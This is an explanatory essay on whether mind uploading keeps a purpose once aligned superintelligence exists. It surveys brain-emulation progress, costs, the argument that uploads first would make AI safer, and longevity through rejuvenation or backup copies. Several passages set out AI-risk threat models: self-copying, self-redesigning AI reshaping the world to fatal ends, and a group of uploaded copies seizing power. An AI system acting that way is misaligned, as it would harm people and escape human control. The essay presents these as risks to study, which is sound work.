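# Whether human uploading keeps a purpose after aligned superintelligence arrives

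## What uploading is and where it stands beside AI

Mind uploading is the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer, where it would go on thinking. The copy is called an upload. The proposed technique, whole brain emulation, would scan the person's brain in detail and simulate its parts so that the whole behaves as the original did. Nobody has done this with a human or mouse brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if a friend asked about a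 childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. By this definition, a chatbot that imitates a dead relative is not an upload, however convincing it is.

Uploading was once a rival to de novo AI, which engineers build and train without copying any particular brain. Today's language models are all de novo AI. Some researchers hoped that uploads would be a safer route to advanced intelligence, since human values might come along with the human brain. That hope depends on uploads arriving in time. Suppose instead that de novo AI leads to aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans in nearly every field and reliably acts on the values or wishes its makers meant it to serve. The transition is the period in which superintelligent AI arrives and takes over most work and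 research. After it, nobody needs uploads to reach advanced intelligence. The open question is whether people would have another reason to become uploads.

### Scan, store, run

Uploading takes three steps, and they come apart.

The standard method of scanning a brain works only on a dead one. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre through the stack of images, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. A connectome alone is not enough to rebuild a mind, because electron microscopes pick up very little of the chemistry at the synapses, the contacts between neurons, and that chemistry helps set how strongly one neuron drives the next.

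A stored scan is a record of a brain, detailed enough to rebuild the mind from, that is kept but not run. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of one human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The wiring information worth extracting from those images would fill only a few petabytes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong written with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody can yet check whether a record is detailed enough, because nobody knows which details matter. Hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the diffusion of signalling molecules all might. If a scan misses something essential, it can't be redone, because scanning destroys the brain.

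To turn the scan into a running emulation, engineers would give each neuron an equation, set its parameters using the scan and recordings of living brains, and connect the whole to a real or virtual body. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but they know much less about the rules for how connections change over hours and days. Without those rules, the memo argues, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. With slightly wrong rules, it might be recognisably the same person but with altered moods and learning, much as if the person had been taking a drug for years.

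Uploading would also need a lot of hardware. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, the processors that also run AI models. The LessWrong memo gives 10,000 to 40,000 for one real-time emulation with more detailed neurons. Claude wrote most of the appendices with the calculations behind that range, so it deserves some caution. In both estimates, though, the limiting factor is memory rather than calculation speed.

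Since the steps are separate, a person may want one and refuse another. Somebody in good health might store a scan as a backup, to be run only if an accident killed them. Somebody who is dying might accept the scan and leave the decision about running it to others, which Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls delayed uploading. A third person might want to come back, but not as software, so their last step would be re-embodiment, which means building a new biological brain and body from the stored scan.

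Re-embodiment resembles the teletransporter, an imaginary machine from philosophy that destroys a person while building a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter. Chalmers points out that the teletransporter preserves the brain's physical organisation, whereas uploading preserves only its functional organisation in a different material. A re-embodied person would again have a living brain, so doubts about whether computers can be conscious do not apply to re-embodiment, but doubts about whether a copy is the same person apply in full. Besides the recording, mapping and modelling capabilities that Zanichelli and colleagues survey, re-embodiment would require the ability to build a brain to order.

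An emulation can also run without being based on a scan of any one person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many individuals to get enough. Such a model could be very useful to medicine, but it would not be an upload of any particular person.

### Destroying the brain or replacing it bit by bit

Slicing is called destructive uploading because it destroys the original brain before the copy starts running. Chalmers also describes a gradual form, which is so far only a thought experiment. A tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour, replaces it and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. The brain is scanned and simulated one cell at a time, so the procedure never requires a complete record of it. If every replacement works perfectly, the patient might not notice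 anything.

A healthy person who wants a backup can use neither method, because the scan must leave the brain intact. The physics makes such a scan look difficult. Resolving individual synapses requires a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. Functional MRI, the best-known way of watching a living brain, resolves about 100 micrometres, which is more than six thousand times too coarse. Two-photon microscopy resolves about one micrometre, but only to a depth of a millimetre. The memo expresses doubt that even a superintelligence would find a way round this, though it acknowledges that its author did not look very hard for one and leaves open a small chance that nanorobots could work.

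Uploading by any method raises two questions that better engineering does not answer. The first is whether the upload is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can have experiences, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough in any material. The second is whether the upload is the same person as the original. An upload could be conscious and still be someone else, just as a perfect twin would have the same kinds of experience as the original but be a different person. Chalmers leans towards thinking that an upload would be conscious, but he is unsure enough about identity that he would hesitate before destructive uploading.

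### What anyone has emulated so far

Schons says an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, wiring that changes with experience, and some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones. No existing model has all of these. The table draws on his essay and on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons | Models |
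|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About half of all neurons | Crawling and basic sensing |
| Larval zebrafish | Under a million | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming responses |
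| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Tiny clinical samples | Full neuron count, estimated wiring |

The worm's row shows that a connectome, or map of neural connections, does not guarantee an emulation. Biologists published the worm's first connectome in 1986, but there is still no faithful emulation of the animal, partly because it twists so much as it crawls that nobody can track all of its neurons.

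The fly has brought the most progress and the most confusion. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned the connectome of a whole fly brain into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, fires when they reach a threshold, and resets. Little of this came from measurement, as Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Every neuron got the same threshold and time constant, and the strength of each connection was its synapse count times one constant that the team found by trial and error. When the researchers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some held while others failed, according to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026).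 This is an impressive result for a model built from wiring and guesswork. But Schons notes that the team had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model does not fly, court or learn.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's figures of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Within days the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress".

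In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a better map, which covers the complete brain and nerve cord of a male fly and is the largest brain map to date. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Within days, hobbyists had it "playing" video games. Mineault looked at the demos whose source he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those demos, he found, do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and some add so much trainable software that the connectome hardly matters.

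The nearest thing to a human-scale upload is a 2024 simulation from Fudan University in China, which modeled all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. It ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The simulation shows that computers can handle the neuron count, but it provides very little information about any person's mind.

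### The price of a mouse

Cost estimates for mapping the mouse brain, an intermediate step between the fly and the human, have changed quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse connectome with electron microscopes. As Schons reports the figures, imaging would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 microscopes for about five years. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the whole job could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons says a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, so the estimate may be too low.

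By 2026 Schons saw a path to the same map in about five years for $100 million. Three advances changed his mind. The first is expansion microscopy, which uses a polymer to swell the tissue up to twenty times so that ordinary light microscopes can be used instead of electron microscopes. The second comes from the nonprofit E11 Bio (2024), which labels neurons with protein "barcodes" that give each cell its own colour. E11 Bio attributes more than 95% of the cost to proofreading. The third is Google's tracing software PATHFINDER, which cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

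These are projections, and they differ widely. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, while Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, expect one for closer to $30 million in the near future. The low figures depend on nearly automatic proofreading, which nobody has yet demonstrated across a whole mouse brain. They also cover only the map, not a running emulation of the mouse. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, and Schons's simple extrapolation puts a first human map at about $100 billion.

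### Why AI looks likely to come first

De novo AI has moved much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts AI models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. The same month, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra had reached 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025, on an earlier version of the set, was about 5%. Neither result makes Astra a general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not claim that it is one. By comparison, the best brain map in the world that month covered one male fly. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a fly-brain version of Super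 Mario 64, in which Mario repeatedly takes off and bumps into a wall, made by a hobbyist who had Astra write all the code.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, while AI draws hundreds of billions of dollars. The memo's author concedes that spending on that scale would bring emulation forward, but thinks it unlikely before AI reaches human level. AI could also speed up emulation by tracing neurons or designing experiments. It can do less to speed up tissue preparation, because the chemistry limits how fast tissue can soak, swell and take up stain. Schons also doubts that gains in individual steps will multiply across such a long process. He took up the subject mainly in the hope that emulation would reduce the dangers of advanced AI, but says he is now less sure of that because AI is moving so fast.

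## The safety case for uploading before AI, and the argument that aligned AI makes it unnecessary

Others before Schons hoped that uploads would make advanced AI less dangerous. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman on whether it would help to have uploads before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans at most or all kinds of thinking. Salamon treats uploads as a step toward safe AGI. The talk comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

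### The case for uploads first

Salamon first argues that AI built from scratch is dangerous. Engineers could copy it onto every available machine and run it faster as hardware improved. Its copies would cooperate easily, and it could redesign itself. Such a system would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most rearrangements on that scale would kill us. The range of possible goals is huge, and designers would have to give it one of the very few that are safe for us.

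An upload would start at or near the target because it would keep the goals and habits of the person it came from. People already know roughly what to expect from other people, including the bad parts, which Salamon acknowledged by showing a picture of marching soldiers.

Salamon then argues that uploading first would allow more time for safety work. Suppose two countries are racing to build AI and one is four years ahead, the lead she says the United States had in the race for the atomic bomb. If the leader gets uploads first and can run them a thousand times faster than a brain, they could do four thousand years of safety work in those four years. Salamon also borrows a joke from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Uploads would speed up whenever computers did, so the computers they used to test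 AI programs would never seem to get faster, and for them the minimum IQ would stop dropping.

Uploads might also slow the race between developers. Competition tempts developers to skimp on safety, but uploads are familiar enough that people could prepare many of the safeguards before the technology arrived. Potentially immortal minds might give more weight to the long term.

Salamon didn't think a world of uploads would last. If human researchers can design AI, faster human researchers can design it sooner, so such a world ends either in AI or in a permanent halt to the research. It could also go wrong before then, for instance if a clan of copies of one person seized power. She thought the odds were probably better with uploads than without. She was least sure whether anyone could make uploads arrive before AI.

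The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that developing uploads first would put another dangerous transition before the arrival of de novo AI. Humanity would still have to live through that arrival sooner or later, because de novo AI can eventually outgrow anything with the architecture of a human brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, sees some merit in this but replies that the upload transition could make the AI transition much safer.

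The disagreement fits in one line. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if biological humans build de novo AI, *u* the risk of the transition to uploads, and *s* the risk if uploads then build the AI. Uploads first is the safer order when

(1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) > 1 − *r*.

If *r* is 20% and *u* is 5%, to use invented figures, then *s* has to be below about 16%. The uploads would need to remove only about a fifth of the danger to offset the danger they add.

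Eth gives reasons to expect a small *u*. The first upload would add one human-level mind to a world that already had seven billion. Psychiatrists could screen it for antisocial tendencies, and brains tolerate small errors. He also expects *s* to be well below *r*, because people could choose clever and ethical candidates for uploading, who would then think faster than any biological researcher. Some AI systems learn human values from human feedback, and uploads could supply far more of it.

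He is less confident about the candidates' ethics. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy of uploads in which the market selects minds for copying based on how profitable they are as workers. Competition in such an economy might also lead firms to treat safeguards as dispensable.

The weakest number in the case is the speed. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, emulations could run at up to about five times human speed on current hardware. The simulation has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all 20,000 or so GPUs must finish one step before any of them starts the next. Calculating the neurons takes 11 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, 20 microseconds are available for each step, but at ten times only 10 are, which is too few. With a fivefold speed-up, an emulation would experience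 twenty years in Salamon's four. Better chips could raise the limit, but they would also run AI faster.

### What partial emulation might give away

Salamon doubts that uploading would come before AI because uploading needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these also helps people who want to build brain-like AI.

Eth calls this neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the human brain without copying anyone's brain. He follows Bostrom in thinking it the most dangerous route. A brain-like system is messier than a clean design and so harder to align, yet it lacks the compassion that comes with a whole human brain. Eth says that expected safety, plotted against resemblance to a human brain, forms a J. Safety falls as systems become more brain-like, then rises steeply once a system is close enough to a person to bring human values with it. A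 project that aims to upload a person therefore has to pass through the stage where safety is lowest.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a LessWrong post, takes this objection furthest. If a team had emulated a mouse and was working its way up to a human, somebody else could take the mouse cortex, multiply it many times over, train it with ordinary machine learning and end up with something powerful that has no human values. The post also argues that the plan faces a dilemma. The plan assumes that an upload could do something AI cannot yet do, such as rapidly improving its own intelligence. If so, the project will have put that ability into a computer some time before the upload is complete, and AI companies could build on it. If the upload has no such ability, it's hard to see how it would protect anyone.

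*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a 2019 workshop exchange in which Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene concluded that emulation might not help AI much, because engineers would have to reproduce what neurons do but not necessarily understand how the whole brain thinks. One commenter under the LessWrong post defends brain mapping on the grounds that the cortex seems to run much the same learning algorithm everywhere, so small studies have already revealed most of what a large map would show about it. The commenter adds that a map would help with human drives such as compassion, which depend on thousands of small and very different groups of neurons. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by about a day.

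The estimate of a day is based on how little neuroscience contributes to AI on average, so it doesn't address the LessWrong argument about a project that gets close to succeeding. Sandberg and Koene's reply has a similar gap. A wiring map may reveal little that would help build AI, but an upload that can form new memories needs the rules by which neurons learn, and a builder of brain-like AI would want those rules most.

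### What lapses when aligned AI arrives

The arrival of aligned superintelligence ends this dispute over what might hasten it and removes most of the original case for uploads.

Inherited motives mattered because engineers did not know how to specify values such as fairness or happiness for a machine. The makers of an aligned superintelligence have solved that problem somehow. Uploads are no longer needed as fast researchers either. The memo puts an hour of emulation at about $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. An emulation would need several hours to write a 2,000-word document that a current language model writes for a few cents. Wiley reports that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two institutes that study existential risk, told the 2019 workshop that little could have helped horses keep up with cars.

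Uploads would also come after AGI. The memo estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take another six months on a very optimistic view, and more likely over a year. Researchers would have to grow neurons to work out the update rules, test the result on at least one mouse, and then scan a human. Each step depends on the one before, and an AGI's intelligence would not speed up the biology.

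Once humanity has survived the arrival of de novo AI, the *r* in the inequality is in the past, and uploads can no longer reduce it. If people still choose to take the risk *u*, it only adds danger.

Uploads could still matter for AI safety if countries banned further AI development before superintelligence arrived and the ban lasted long enough for emulation to mature. The memo's estimate of this chance is about 1%, based on a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and a 10% chance that geopolitics would permit such a ban. These figures are guesses about a world without aligned superintelligence. Uploads might also serve as a safeguard after the transition if AI seemed aligned but later failed or drifted.

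Without the safety case, uploading looks like a personal choice. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 427*, Clark (2025) describes a vision of success in which people solve alignment, the economy changes beyond recognition, and brain-computer interfaces and uploading become possible later. People may then upload themselves, merge with machines and leave the planet, or stay on Earth as they are. Machines watch over all of them, and the scenario does not require anyone to upload.

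### The substitution argument

Why would anyone choose it, then? One answer is that nobody has a good reason to. The substitution argument goes like this:

1. People want uploading for the sake of some good, such as a longer life or a sharper mind.
2. Aligned superintelligence can supply that good by other means and at less risk.
3. If a safer way to get the same good is available, nobody needs the riskier one.
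4. So uploading is unnecessary.

The third premise usually goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. Uploading could be unnecessary and still be permissible or fun, so the argument gives no grounds for banning it. But if the argument succeeds, a person who uploads risks death or unconsciousness and gets nothing they couldn't have had without uploading.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which has to hold for every good that uploading might bring. One exception is enough to resist the argument, and there are four places to look for one.

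Some goods may be available only through uploading. A biological brain runs at one speed in one place, and there could be experiences that no such brain can have, however much help it gets.

Other goods consist in doing or being something yourself. The LessWrong essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* has a good example. Its author wants "to solve math problems for the next ten thousand years" and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them. A superintelligence could prove every theorem by lunchtime and this wish would still be unfulfilled. (Whether people would lose their sense of purpose in such a world is a larger question.)

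The argument that aligned AI makes uploading unnecessary assumes an AI that reliably does what it should. But alignment may be imperfect, and a third group of people, those who aren't sure their AI is reliable, might want some human minds to be able to check it. Telling them that the AI can do the checking would be circular, since its reliability is what they doubt.

Finally, some people may want to be digital for its own sake. Premise 1 is false for them, since uploading is not a means to anything else, and AI can't give them what they want another way.

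A goal that an aligned AI can't achieve on someone's behalf does not necessarily require uploading. The mathematician wants to solve problems personally, so having an AI solve them would not satisfy that wish, but an aligned AI might keep a biological mathematician healthy for a very long time and supply problems of the right difficulty. Uploading, moreover, grants the wish only if the upload is the mathematician. The essay leaves open how far an emulation's work would satisfy the original's wish to be personally involved. A wish that refers to one particular person, in one particular place and time, may not survive the transfer.

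From here on, each proposed purpose of uploading therefore faces three questions:

- **Can AI supply the good without uploading?** This is premise 2, applied to one good at a time. If AI can supply only part of the good, only the rest still counts in favour of uploading.
- **Does uploading really supply it?** Advocates often compare an AI's limited help with an upload that works perfectly. The upload might not be conscious, might not be the same person, or might be too slow or too expensive to do the job.
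- **Is the remainder worth the risk?** What counts is the difference between uploading and the best alternative. An upload might live for a million years, but if a rejuvenated body could last nearly as long, then the gain is only the difference between them.

The answer to the third question also depends on the person and the procedure. A dying patient with no other treatment has far less to lose than a healthy thirty-year-old, and storing a scan after death risks nobody's life.

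### Whether aligned AI would upload people by default

The test depends on an AI being able to serve people without uploading them. GeneSmith, a writer on LessWrong, thinks that in the end it cannot. GeneSmith's short post *De-facto uploading* starts with an AI aligned with one person. When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it can ask, but people answer slowly, and nobody can easily copy them to get more answers at once. To act quickly and on a large scale, the AI has to predict the person's answers. Those answers depend on the situation and on the person's memories and experiences, so a model that predicts well in every situation must contain a large part of those memories and experiences. In the limit, GeneSmith concludes, the model is an upload, and aligned AI brings uploading "by default".

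*Alignment as uploading with more steps* considers a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that building a smarter agent aligned with a typical person is very difficult in practice unless the agent contains an emulation of that person, whether or not its builders intended one. The stronger claim is that perfect alignment is impossible without an emulation. The essay presents even the stronger claim as reasonably plausible. If it is true, the substitution argument has a serious problem, because the AI that was supposed to make uploading unnecessary would itself contain uploads.

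The argument depends on the words "in the limit", and an aligned AI has little reason to go that far. The essay grants that the AI needn't know how a woman bends her wrist when she flosses. Most of what an assistant does for someone requires knowing much less than their whole mind, as is true of a good doctor or a close friend. The essay replies that friends are close to the extent that they simulate each other in detail. That may be true, but even the closest friends have very rough models of each other, and they ask when they aren't sure. An AI can also ask, saving its questions for decisions that matter and otherwise preferring steps that are easy to undo.

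An AI that observed a person would also be short of information. The memo estimates that recording a human brain's wiring takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits. If, for illustration, an AI watched someone for eighty years and learned a thousand bits about them every second, it would collect about 2.5 × 10¹² bits, or one part in several thousand. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since much of the wiring may make no difference to who someone is, and an AI could fill in a lot from what it knows about people in general. But those details would be typical of similar people, and wouldn't recover specifics of the person's own life, such as an afternoon at age nine that they have forgotten.

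Better prediction needn't lead to an emulation. A program can imitate a person by producing one thing they might do, but to predict them it has to give the odds of everything they might do, which can mean running the imitation many times and counting the results. Prediction can therefore be harder than being the person, and training might produce a predictor that is smarter than they are. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an alien actress who can play a human without being anything like one.

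The essay suggests that careful training could avoid this. The learner would start from scratch and receive recordings of the person's brain. These would become increasingly out of date as training went on, so the learner would have to work out the person's choice rather than read it off. This might work, but it is a plan for building an upload on purpose. The essay also says that a naive approach would not succeed by default, which hardly fits with the idea that uploads would appear without anyone trying to build them.

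On biological views, an accurate predictive model of a person can't itself be a person, because nothing in it is alive. Functionalists can also deny that it is one, since a model can give the right answers by a completely different process from the brain's. It might predict what somebody wants very well and have no experiences at all. But if the model is accurate because it reproduces how that person's memories and moods affect one another, a functionalist would have to take seriously the possibility that it is a conscious person. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two kinds of model, so you would have to examine how the model works.

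Even a conscious model would be a poor substitute for the uploading that people hope for. The AI might run it for a few seconds to answer a question about a holiday and then switch it off, which would do nothing for someone who wanted to live another thousand years. A preference model also needs constant correction to stay useful as the living person changes, whereas an upload would develop independently of her. According to the essay, the upload would probably have to keep studying her just to go on understanding her goals.

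*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2026) proposes giving people their own language models, trained "in the spirit of uploading" to imitate each user's values and preferences. The models are meant to amplify their users, who go on living and making their own decisions. Such a model is a simulation, like the one trained on somebody's diary, rather than an emulation.

If an AI found that its models of humans were becoming people, it would have a reason to stop, because it would be creating someone each time it had a question and ending them, or at least pausing them, once it had the answer. Some of the humans being modeled might also have refused to be uploaded. An AI aligned with them would keep its models too rough to be people, or ask permission first.

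## Living indefinitely in a rejuvenated body or as a backed-up mind

Life extension is probably the best-known reason for uploading. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Philosophy of Mind Uploading*, a 2014 post by an advocate of longevity research, describes a large group of people who see uploading as a way to live far longer. Its author thinks medicine will get there sooner, through rejuvenation, meaning repair that returns an ageing body to youthful health and holds it there. Aligned superintelligence might offer both. To compare how long each could keep someone alive, assume for now that an upload is conscious and is the same person as the original. (If it isn't, uploading is death and there is nothing to compare.)

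### A body that stops ageing

People who stopped ageing would still die of accidents, infections and violence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates how long they would last. In developed countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from external causes. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation would hold everybody's risk at about 0.07% for good. When the yearly risk is constant, the mean remaining lifespan is one divided by the risk:

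1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years.

Most people would die before reaching the mean lifespan, because a few very long lives raise it. The share still alive after *t* years is e^(−0.0007*t*), which falls to one half after ln 2 / 0.0007, or about 990 years. One person in ten would die within 150 years, and one in ten would live past 3,200.

The answer depends heavily on whose death rate one holds constant. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to Swiss life tables. The risk of death at age thirty gives a median of 1,759 years, and the risk at age eight, when it is lowest, gives 10,395.

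Bostrom calls his figure conservative. A superintelligence could also prevent many deaths unrelated to ageing, such as those from infectious disease, accidents and suicidal depression. If it cut the risk of death to a tenth, the mean lifespan would rise to about 14,000 years. The figure also excludes uploading with periodic backups, which Bostrom says could yield "vastly longer lifespans".

### Repairing a brain without replacing the person

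Bostrom's calculation assumes complete rejuvenation, and the brain may be the hardest organ to rejuvenate. Efimov and colleagues ask how long people would live if medicine cured every part of ageing except somatic mutations, the DNA errors that cells collect during life. In their model, these mutations cut the median lifespan from 1,759 years to 156. The liver replaces its dead cells and would last more than 37,000 years, but the model assumes that neurons are never replaced. Each neuron picks up about 24 mutations a year and has a 0.24% yearly chance of dying from one. At that rate, about 38% of neurons would be dead by about 198 years, the age by which half of all brains fail in the model.

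These numbers are not a forecast. The chance that a mutation kills a cell is the hardest input to estimate, and Efimov and colleagues chose a value near the high end of the plausible range, which shortens the predicted lives. On the other hand, they ignore mutations that damage a neuron without killing it. They also assume that nobody transplants tissue or slows the mutations, but a superintelligence would presumably try both.

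Surgeons could replace a failing heart without affecting the patient's memories. But *Replacement‐Based Ageing Interventions for Systemic Rejuvenation* (Olaisen, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) lists brain replacement "with preserved self-identity" among the main unsolved challenges. When a workshop moderator asked Vadim Gladyshev of Harvard what medicine might replace by 2100, he suggested the whole body except the head.

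Slowing the damage would avoid the problem. Bowhead whales make large amounts of a protein called CIRBP, which helps to mend broken DNA. Olaisen and colleagues report that it improved DNA repair in human cells and lengthened the lives of fruit flies. Editing errors out of neurons that already have them would be much harder, but comparing many cells would recover the person's original DNA, because different neurons have different errors. Memories have no such redundancy, as far as anyone knows, and a neuron's particular pattern of connections is lost when it dies.

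New neurons could still restore function. ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, has chosen a team for a five-year programme to grow grafts for damaged neocortex, the largest part of the brain. According to ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*, no existing technology can repair this tissue and restore its connections. Fight Aging!'s *ARPA-H Launches Program to Develop Replacement Brain Tissue* notes that when a slow-growing tumour destroys part of the brain, undamaged parts can take over some of its work, so surgeons might add new tissue gradually and let it take on functions in the same way. A patient could regain a general ability such as speech this way, but it is much less clear whether the memory of one particular afternoon would also move to the new tissue.

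Memory raises a different problem over centuries, even in a brain that never loses a neuron. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so nobody has seen what happens to memory after 900 years. The 2026 LessWrong memo put the record of a brain's wiring at 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits. If, very generously, all of that capacity were free for new memories and a person stored a thousand bits a second, the brain would fill up after about 540,000 years, far beyond Bostrom's 1,400 but short of a million. The real limit is surely much lower, because most of the wiring has other uses. Brains also forget, so a person of 900 might remember the last few decades well and almost nothing of the first hundred years.

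An upload would start with the same limits, since it copies the brain that has them. Engineers might later add memory, but that would change how the mind works. An AI could keep a diary for either kind of person, though reading about a wedding is different from remembering it. A stored scan made soon after the wedding would contain the memory itself, but restoring it would be possible only if someone could work out how to put it back into the mind.

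### How copies extend a life

An upload can outlast any one computer if other computers hold copies. Suppose that there are three copies, that each has a one in a thousand chance of destruction in a year, that they fail independently, and that somebody replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is then 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the mean time until that happens would be a billion years.

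The assumption that copies fail independently is weak, because a war, a flaw in their shared software or a decision by whoever controls them could destroy them all at once. The table adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of such an event. All the figures are illustrative.

| Copies | Yearly chance of losing all by separate accidents | Mean without a shared risk | Mean with a shared risk of one in a million |
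|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 999 years |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 million years | 500,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 999,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion years | 1 million years |

With one copy, the upload has a shorter life expectancy than Bostrom's rejuvenated body. Three copies bring it close to the limit set by the shared risk, and a fourth adds only about a thousand years. Beyond that, the only way to live much longer is to reduce the shared risk.

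Repairs matter as much as the number of copies. Assuming no shared risk, the last of three copies would survive for a mean of about 1,800 years if nobody replaced lost ones, and about 116,000 years if somebody checked once a century and replaced any that were lost. Archivists already work this way. Because no storage medium lasts for ever, an article in the computing magazine ACM Queue recommends frequent audits of several copies in different "failure domains", so that one disaster cannot reach them all.

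### A chance of surviving for ever

Even a billion years is finite. With any fixed number of copies, the chance of losing them all in a given year is small but constant, so the loss will almost certainly happen eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, ask how quickly the number of copies must grow to leave some chance of never losing them. If each copy has a yearly risk *µ* and there are *N*(*t*) copies in year *t*, the chance of surviving for ever is the infinite product

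P = (1 − *µ*^*N*(1)) × (1 − *µ*^*N*(2)) × (1 − *µ*^*N*(3)) × …

When every factor is above zero, this product stays above zero exactly when the yearly risks *µ*^*N*(*t*) have a finite sum. Adding one copy a year is more than enough, because the risks then shrink by the same factor each year. Sandberg and Armstrong show that logarithmic growth is also enough. If *N*(*t*) is the logarithm of *t* to base *a*, then *µ*^*N*(*t*) equals *t* raised to the power −log_*a*(1/*µ*). The sum is finite when this power is below −1, which happens when *a* is between 1 and 1/*µ*. With a larger base, the number of copies grows too slowly and the sum is infinite.

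This takes very few copies. If *µ* stays at one in a thousand, a person could start with three copies and add one in year 10, another in year 100, another in year 1,000 and so on. Each stage lasts ten times as long as the one before, but its yearly risk is a thousand times smaller, so it adds only a hundredth as much risk overall. The chance of ever losing every copy is about nine in a billion. After a million years the person would need only nine copies.

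The theorem does not remove the shared risk of losing all copies at once. Sandberg and Armstrong note that surviving for ever is impossible if this risk never falls towards zero. Some shared risks come from the backup system itself, which might fail to detect a destroyed copy or replace it with a faulty one. They suggest running several independent repair systems, with a further system to repair those. Other shared risks come from outside, and the last of these is that matter may eventually become too unstable to store anything. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice.

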